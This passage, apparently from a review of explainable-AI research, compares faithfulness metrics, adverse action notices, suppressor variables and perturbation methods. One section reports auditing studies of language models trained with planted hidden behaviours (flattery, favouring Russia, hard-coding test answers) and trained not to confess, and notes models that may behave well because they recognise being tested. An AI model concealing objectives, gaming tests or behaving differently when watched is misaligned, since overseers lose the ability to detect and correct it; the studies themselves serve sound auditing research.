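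Azzolin and colleagues also show why the strictest specification may be useless. Under this specification, an explanation is perfect only if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. For a graph classifier that never gives two different graphs the same internal representation, the only perfect explanation is the entire graph. This is true whatever the network has learned, so the explanation is uninformative.

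### What readers take an explanation to mean

If an explanation doesn't come with a definite claim, someone has to supply one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, look to its readers for that claim. They call the usual requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Their main case is a type of text classifier in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor could not have used anything else.

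But the selector can classify the text itself and encode its decision in the pattern of highlights, for example by choosing words near the start of a text for one class and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it matched one such model's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern, but the usual definition doesn't rule that out.

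The selector could also base its decision on information it leaves out of the highlight. Suppose it classifies a review as negative because the film is about Iran, then passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight accurately shows the predictor's input, but a reader would mistake it for the reason for the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg want developers to find out how people will interpret highlighted words and then build a system for which that interpretation is true. People might see the highlights as a summary prepared before the decision or as evidence gathered afterwards. If people see them as evidence, Jacovi and Goldberg propose a model that first classifies the full text and then highlights words that would lead it to the same class without the rest of the text. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, though other words may have influenced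 it too.

How someone interprets an explanation also determines which metric is relevant. Someone who takes the highlighted words to be enough for the model's decision needs a test like sufficiency. If they believe that no other words mattered, they also need to know what happens when those other words change.

Shanklin and colleagues agree that faithfulness is incomplete without such a claim, but they ask what justifies attaching a particular claim to an explanation. They look for this justification in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves, because readers' expectations vary and can be mistaken.

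### Adverse action notices

Their test case is the adverse action notice, which a US lender must send after denying credit. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still give accurate principal reasons. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, since a lender that has to state its reasons is less likely to use forbidden ones. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and be able to correct errors in their records.

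Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, then reports those with the largest shares as the reasons. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant.

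Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure is equivalent to maximising a form of faithfulness correlation:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D\sim\kappa}\Big(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Big)$$

$N$ is the set of $k$ factors in the notice, and $D$ is a randomly drawn group of factors whose values the evaluator replaces with the reference applicant's. $\kappa$ is the weighting that corresponds to Shapley values. A notice scores well if drops tend to be large when many of its factors are replaced. The bank therefore has to justify both the reference applicant and the weighting.

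Even in a linear model, the main reason for a prediction can depend on the reference applicant. Suppose each missed payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default and each $1,000 of income subtracts 0.03. An applicant earns $45,000 and has missed two payments. If the reference is a barely approved applicant who earns $50,000 and has missed no payments, the missed payments contribute 1.0 to the difference in log-odds and income contributes 0.15. If the reference is a strong applicant who earns $120,000 and has missed none, the missed payments still contribute 1.0, but income contributes 2.25 and becomes the main reason.

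Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender denied the application, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know how far they are from the threshold. Under the official interpretation of the rule, lenders may compare the applicant with those who scored at or just above the passing mark, but they may also use the average of all applicants, so the law doesn't fully settle the choice. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, although its published illustration uses a stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature.

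The setting gives less guidance on interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the shared effect, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.

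Yet correcting either of the omitted factors alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the notice. If the record of credit use contains a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The three most relevant notices compare as follows:

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Largest drop from correcting one | Drop from correcting both |
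|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Credit history, missed payments | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would put credit history and credit use in the notice. But correcting both achieves no more than correcting one of them, so an applicant who can correct two factors would do better to correct credit history and missed payments. A notice listing those two would leave out credit use, which matters as much as credit history.

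Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement for the Shapley rule. Dividing a shared effect avoids counting it twice, but the aim of helping applicants find errors is a reason not to divide it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when two factors are redundant, as in the guarantor model, because neither gets any credit. The official interpretation gives no rule for ranking factors that act together, and it does not require lenders to explain how a factor affected the decision. A bank that uses Shapley values would therefore have to argue that a "principal reason" is a factor that accounts for a large share of the difference in score.

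### Features with no link to the outcome

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want researchers to define the problem an explanation should solve before they design a method or a metric. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring model discriminates by sex, while a physician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on biologically irrelevant features. A developer may only want to know which inputs the model could do without. Haufe and colleagues argue that no current method answers all three questions.

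Their main example of the harm is the suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical link to the outcome but helps the model use another feature. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. A model that subtracts the normal effect of age will detect the disease more accurately, although age alone does not predict who has it. A doctor who knows age is unrelated to the disease and sees it ranked as important may wrongly conclude that the model is faulty.

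Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal version. The outcome $z$ is 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is unrelated noise:

$$x_1=z+\eta \qquad x_2=\eta \qquad s=x_1-x_2=z$$

The model is perfect because $x_2$ cancels the noise in $x_1$. If we remove $x_2$ by setting its weight to zero, the model outputs $z+\eta$, and its mean squared error rises from 0 to the variance of the noise. Removing $x_1$ instead raises the error to 1 plus that variance. If the variance is 4, the informative feature $x_1$ has an importance of 5 and the suppressor $x_2$ has an importance of 4, although $x_2$ alone predicts the outcome no better than chance.

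Wilming and colleagues derive the same kind of result for pixel-flipping and permutation importance when the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Haufe and colleagues conclude that removal-based metrics will give higher scores to explanations that rank suppressors highly. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested popular explanation methods on nonlinear image tasks with suppressors in the background. The methods often located the class-defining pixels no better than random numbers or edge detectors did.

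Observational Shapley values, which fill in unknown features with realistic values, don't avoid the problem. Among patients with the same high blood pressure, younger ones are more likely to have the disease because age explains less of their reading, so age becomes informative once blood pressure is known. Statisticians call this collider bias, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring importance requires knowing the causal relations that produce it.

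The reply is that suppressors do affect the model's predictions. If a clerk types 70 instead of 40 for a patient's age and leaves the blood pressure unchanged, the prediction changes, so an attribution that gave age zero importance would misdescribe the model. The Pattern method gives the suppressor zero importance because it measures how each feature varies with the model's output, and $x_2$ does not vary with $z$. That would suit a scientist looking for signs of the disease, but it could lead a developer to delete an input that the model needs. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguished between attributions that are true to the data and those that are true to the model.

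Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" $x_2$, since its output is statistically independent of that feature. The answer depends on whether other features change along with it. When a healthy patient grows older, blood pressure also rises, and the two changes cancel in the model's output. Changing only the age entered into the model leaves blood pressure fixed, so the output changes. Sarpong and Commey likewise distinguish a feature's attribution from its causal effect, and warn that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

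An evaluator can specify this difference by choosing whether to alter age alone or age and blood pressure together. A link between a feature and the real outcome is a fact about the world rather than the model's behaviour, so it is best treated as a separate requirement, in addition to faithfulness, for some uses of an explanation.

Both requirements can matter in lending. A suppressor could belong in an adverse action notice, since the rule concerns the factors that the lender actually scored. But changing it might improve the applicant's score without making repayment more likely. Similarly, a high attribution for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model uses sex as a predictor or uses it to remove irrelevant differences between men and women from another feature. The attribution alone can't show which. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021)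 acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Choosing the flattering metric

If the right metric depends on the context, a developer can score an explanation with several metrics, report the most favourable one and then find a purpose that fits it. Haufe and colleagues note that the inventor of an explanation method can make it look especially faithful this way. Azzolin and colleagues raise the same concern about banks, and argue that anyone who certifies an explanation as faithful must disclose the metric's settings.

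Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the specification together with its justification. Outsiders can then challenge it, but publication alone doesn't stop a developer from choosing the specification after seeing the results. A stronger safeguard is to fix and publish it before calculating any scores.

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a card that could record such a commitment. It would accompany any study that introduces a metric. Researchers would use it to state the property the metric is meant to measure, the metric's assumptions and known failures, and how a method could score well without being better. They would also state which property takes priority if metrics conflict, and why that priority suits the intended use.

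Their sample card for deletion warns that a method could score well by picking features whose removal produces strange inputs. It prioritizes deletion over insertion when an auditor needs to know which features the model cannot work without. Such documentation can easily contain mistakes. This card treats a high deletion score as good, although a smaller area under the deletion curve is normally better, and the template has no field for stating which direction is better.

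Gipiškis and Kurasova describe the card as a minimal standard that doesn't settle which properties explanations should have. They designed it for researchers who propose metrics, so a bank that later uses a metric would need its own similar record. They also don't require anyone to complete the card before seeing the results. Even a commitment made in advance offers limited protection if the developer already knows from earlier tests which metric gives its method a better score. It would offer more protection if a regulator or an outside auditor chose the specification.

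## The view that explanations should be judged by what an overseer can do with them

People who oversee a model usually want an explanation to help them make a decision. A bank's auditor may want to predict how a loan model will treat new applicants, or find out whether it relies on a feature it shouldn't use. A hospital may have to decide whether to switch off a diagnostic system. On this view, an explanation should be judged by whether people make such decisions better with it than without it. Disagreement among faithfulness metrics then matters less than it seems, because none of the metrics measures people's decisions.

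One argument for the view is that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model's raw weights. They describe the model completely, and a computer can use them to reproduce every output, but people can't interpret them.

Another argument is that an overseer may learn nothing from an explanation with a perfect score if the metric doesn't test the change they care about.

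### What an attribution can leave open

Suppose a lender's model uses a single feature, the share of available credit that an applicant already uses. Here are two possible models:

| Credit in use | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 40% (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give the feature an attribution of +0.20 in either model. Setting the feature to its baseline lowers the score by exactly 0.20, so the attribution has zero infidelity for that removal. But using more credit would raise the applicant's score in model A and not in model B. The attribution is the same for both, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether using more credit would raise the score.

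Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity, has this problem. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the score's average over the baseline. They define linearity for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. A method is linear if it gives a feature the same attribution as it would if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

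For an additive model $s(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the two properties allow only one attribution for feature *j*:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's value under the baseline. This depends on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline, but not on its slope near the input. To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the function's behaviour near the input and then bend it farther away until the average produces whatever attribution they want. This works if the baseline includes values outside the region of interest and the model could be any of a fairly rich class of functions, as neural networks can.

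The theorem concerns a user who must choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as "raising this feature raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score". The hypotheses cover changes to the feature within a fixed distance of its current value. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any decision rule to it. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that is true, each in the worst case over the possible models. For any complete and linear method,

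$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so the attribution adds nothing. Here the explanation fails in the region around the input itself, however small that region is, whereas in Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem the neighbourhood where it fails could be far from anything the user cares about.

The theorem covers only worst-case models, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked whether its attribution revealed the direction of the effect or whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data,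 but no method did well on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and overseers seldom need to know the effect of a single pixel.

The theorem does not apply in some cases. All the common methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. An overseer who knows more about the model than the attribution shows may also be able to rule out the cases where the attribution would mislead.

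The most direct solution is to change the feature and observe the score. If there is a known limit on how steeply the score can change, any effect large enough to matter must extend over a range of values, so enough random trials will detect it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where an X-ray might have a watermark. About 20,000 model runs are enough to detect whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

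Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the task before choosing a method. Shanklin and colleagues similarly advise justifying a metric's specification by its use. Bilodeau and colleagues' advice goes further, because a direct test of the model may make the attribution unnecessary.

### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

Direct tests work when the overseer already suspects a particular feature. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder case, where the overseer doesn't know what to look for.

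They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. To create flawed models, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as flawed if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class. It counted as sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal.

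They then measured the visual similarity of heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical. On images with the tag, the flawed bone-age model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. The sound model ignored the tag, but its heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal. An overseer could easily conclude that the sound model was using the tag. No method reliably revealed that a model was using background blur.

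On images without the tag, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown flaw, but by their own rule of thumb these values indicate only weak similarity, so the flaw did change the heatmaps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of flawed and sound models, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. But an overseer with only one model has no sound model to compare it with, and a changed heatmap doesn't identify the flaw.

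An experiment with 200 people is more informative about practical use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and one group received a warning about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the experiment tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on concepts the user has defined, and a method that shows the most influential training images. The median ratings were:

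| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without the warning, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model a point below the sound one, so these explanations helped somewhat. But their median rating for the flawed model was 3, the middle of the scale, which would give a hospital no clear reason to withdraw it.

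### Predicting what a model will do

Other experiments test whether explanations help people predict a model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five methods on text and tables. It found clear improvements only for LIME on tables and for a prototype-based method on the task of predicting the effect of changing an input. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

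Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images along with the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted the model's output for seven new images that had no heatmaps. They did this three times. The measure of usefulness is

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}}$$

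averaged over the three rounds. There were three tasks. One used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and another used a network that distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The last used a standard image network that often confused two species of fox.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
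| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap, made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network, raised accuracy in the last husky-or-wolf round from 63% to 84%. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail there because they show which regions the network uses but not what it detects in them. If the ears are highlighted for both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

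Colin and colleagues also compared each method's utility with its faithfulness, as measured by the deletion curve. This comparison is the most direct test of whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores.

That is a serious result for anyone who chooses explanations by deletion alone, but it comes from six methods and three tasks, one of which had no useful explanations to identify. It also covers only deletion, a metric whose rankings are known to depend heavily on the baseline. A metric that altered the background and the animal separately might have predicted success on the husky-or-wolf task much better.

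Other evidence on the question is indirect. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct. The participants' accuracy correlated only weakly (−0.12 to 0.22) with three automatic scores for the heatmaps. Those scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps a box a person drew around the object, so they test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

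*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used a perturbation-based fidelity score in a study of ways to train image models to avoid shortcuts. One training method could make the models more robust to changes in the shortcut while lowering the fidelity of their explanations. A good model can therefore have explanations that score poorly, but the study did not test whether the explanations helped an overseer.

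### Audits of models with planted flaws

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same kind of test to language models by planting a flaw and checking whether an auditor can find it. In one 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Most of the tools in these audits prompt the model in unusual ways or read its activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes text) rather than produce feature attributions.

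Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour either with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. Its success rates included these:

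| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a chat with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. The tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

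Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. One model was trained to cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to test cases. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can label, found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. This supports the case against relying on faithfulness scores, because judging the tool's output alone would have made it look more useful than it was. But the study computed no faithfulness metric, so it doesn't show whether such a score would have predicted success.

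Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function. It did so in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

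They turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents saw only the original conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. All three had been useful in earlier audits of planted flaws, but none improved the predictions here for either of the two target models or any of the three families of AI agent.

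Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because training a model to have a narrow flaw can leave a trace in its activations unrelated to the current prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the claims about edits that mattered came with an explicit statement that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

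Their test also has limits, since it excluded tools that alter the model's activations, and some of the outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Anyone with access to the model could settle these claims directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, but Karvonen and colleagues see the test as a proxy for questions that no simple experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested.

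A planted flaw can also be weaker than its designers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the base model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor fails to find the flaw in one of the other six, the tool may not be at fault.

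### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

There is little sign that practitioners use faithfulness metrics to settle conflicts between explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree.

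In a separate study, 25 academics and industry practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions about criminal defendants. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that included it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

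The researchers also asked how participants handled such conflicts at work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, and five (36%) had no clear way to decide. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86%. The other two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

Asking users which explanation they prefer is a poor way to measure usefulness. A loan officer who trusts the explanation that matches their intuition will tend to overlook the surprising features that an audit should find. The overseer view is much stronger when researchers instead measure the quality of people's decisions.

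### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will also require explanations to serve the people who use them, though it does not prescribe a faithfulness metric. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and their design must let the people overseeing them understand their limits, override their output and stop them. People affected by certain decisions have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk category includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it would cover the bank's loan model.

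As of December 2026, the requirements for transparency and human oversight do not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed.

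### Objections to task tests

Testing explanations on real tasks takes more work than calculating a metric. Simple tasks can be inexpensive to test, and Colin and colleagues put their cost at about $50 per method and task. But their participants were members of the public, and a test with doctors or bank auditors would cost far more.

Automated auditors require fewer resources, but AuditBench still needed more than 11,000 runs of its agent. Sheshadri and colleagues considered it impractical to repeat this for every design decision, so they developed their tools using a quicker check of whether the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. The tool-to-agent gap shows that such a check can mislead. Developers who adopt task tests will still need quicker proxies, and will need to find out which ones predict success.

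The results also depend on the task and the user. In Colin's experiment, gradient heatmaps were among the least useful explanations in the task with huskies and wolves but tied for the most useful in the task with leaves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, and found that the explanations helped weak AI models make predictions but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. Choosing a task and a group of users is much like choosing a metric's specification, and a developer could choose a task and users that give flattering results.

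The most serious objection is that an explanation can help people without being faithful. Nguyen and colleagues included heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. On ordinary photographs, people who saw the classifier's confidence score judged its labels about 4 percentage points more accurately than an automatic rule based on confidence alone. Adding a heatmap raised this advantage to 6 to 8 points, even when the heatmap came from the object-finding program. Those heatmaps may have helped simply by drawing attention to the object.

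An explanation can also reveal the model's answer without giving the reason for it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that explanations written by people do this about 85% of the time on one text dataset and 97% on another. If people see such an explanation while predicting the model's output, they can score well without understanding the model. Colin and colleagues avoided this by hiding the heatmaps during the test.

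A heatmap that doesn't depend on the classifier may be enough for someone who only wants to catch wrong labels. But it would be useless to an auditor trying to find out what the classifier relies on, because it would look the same for every classifier. A task test can expose this problem if it includes a control explanation made without the model, as Colin's did, and requires people to tell a sound model from a flawed one.

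## Whether better perturbations bring the metrics into agreement

If unfamiliar inputs cause much of the disagreement between metrics, making the altered inputs more familiar to the model should raise the rank correlation. Researchers have tried this by retraining the model, by filling the gaps more realistically, and by training models to accept missing features.

Most of their experiments measure agreement between the two removal orders that gave Tomsett and colleagues opposite rankings. With a good attribution, the model's performance falls quickly in a top-first test and stays high for as long as possible in a bottom-first test.

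### Retraining the model after each removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR, in 2019. An evaluator who uses it on images takes these steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image, say 10%, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
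4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with larger shares.

The new model has learned from images with gaps, so a fall in its accuracy should mean that the missing pixels held useful information. But the result describes the new model, which may work differently from the original. Suppose the original model uses only the first of the two thermometers that always show the same reading. A correct attribution ranks the first thermometer highest. When ROAR removes that thermometer's reading, the new model learns to use the other one, and accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct attribution looks worthless. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) also warns that retraining can give inaccurate results when features are highly correlated.

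Retraining also failed to make the two removal orders agree. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) ranked eight attribution methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and three smoothed variants of each. When a constant colour replaced the removed pixels, the rank correlation between the results of removing the top-ranked pixels first and removing the bottom-ranked pixels first was 0.01 for the original network and −0.01 after retraining.

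### How the shape of the gaps can reveal the class

Rong and colleagues found a flaw in ROAR that helps explain this. Suppose a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution highlights the object, so the evaluator blanks out pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can then classify every picture correctly from the position of the blanked-out pixels, even though the object is gone.

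They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side is all the information the altered image contains about the class, which largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The evaluator wants to measure only $I(x';C\mid M)$, the information from the remaining pixel values. The mask's own information about the class, $I(M;C)$, distorts the measurement. The last term could cancel it, but that term is zero when the mask can be determined from the altered image, as it can when the gaps have a constant colour.

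Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, to see how much the masks revealed. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

This leak keeps accuracy high in both tests, which counts against an attribution in the top-first test and in its favour in the bottom-first test. Among the four variants of integrated gradients, the smoothed version ranked last in the top-first test and first in the bottom-first test.

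### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues' remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the gaps hard to detect:

1. Set each missing pixel equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones.
2. Solve these equations together, since some of the neighbours may also be missing.
3. Add a little random noise, so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.
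4. Measure the original network's accuracy on the result, without retraining.

With this filler, retraining hardly changed the ranking of the eight methods. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 top-first and 0.94 bottom-first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a constant-colour filler. Skipping the retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to about 33 seconds. The filler relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so ROAD works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out.

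Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images, and repeated the experiment on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of food. The correlations between the top-first and bottom-first rankings were:

| Filler | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, original network | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
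| Constant colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Neighbouring pixels | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

The paper's main text reports impressive CIFAR-10 results for the first two fillers. The improvement for the original network is more likely due to more familiar inputs, because that network had no chance to learn what the masks reveal.

The Food-101 results, in an appendix, are much less favourable. Without retraining, the setting ROAD uses, agreement fell from 0.32 to about zero. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that many of the curves nearly overlap, so small differences can change the ranking.

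The GAN's results also fit poorly with the view that unfamiliar inputs cause the disagreement. Its filled pixels were the hardest for a separate network to detect, yet filling with the GAN produced less agreement than filling from neighbouring pixels in three of the four columns. The GAN may have introduced problems of its own, since it sometimes invented features, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and left artefacts when most of the image was missing.

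The same appendix contains better evidence for that view. Rong and colleagues also report how well the rankings agree when the removal order stays the same and only the filler changes. For the original networks, the correlations were:

| Fillers compared | CIFAR-10, top-first | CIFAR-10, bottom-first | Food-101, top-first | Food-101, bottom-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour and neighbouring pixels | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
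| Constant colour and GAN | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.35 | −0.41 |
| Neighbouring pixels and GAN | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The two more realistic fillers agree well with each other on both datasets, although they work very differently, and neither agrees well with the constant colour. So realistic inputs seem to reduce the disagreement from the choice of filler, but they don't reliably reduce disagreement between removal orders. This fits Shanklin and colleagues' distinction between good fillers, which can estimate the same quantity, and the two removal orders, which measure different quantities.

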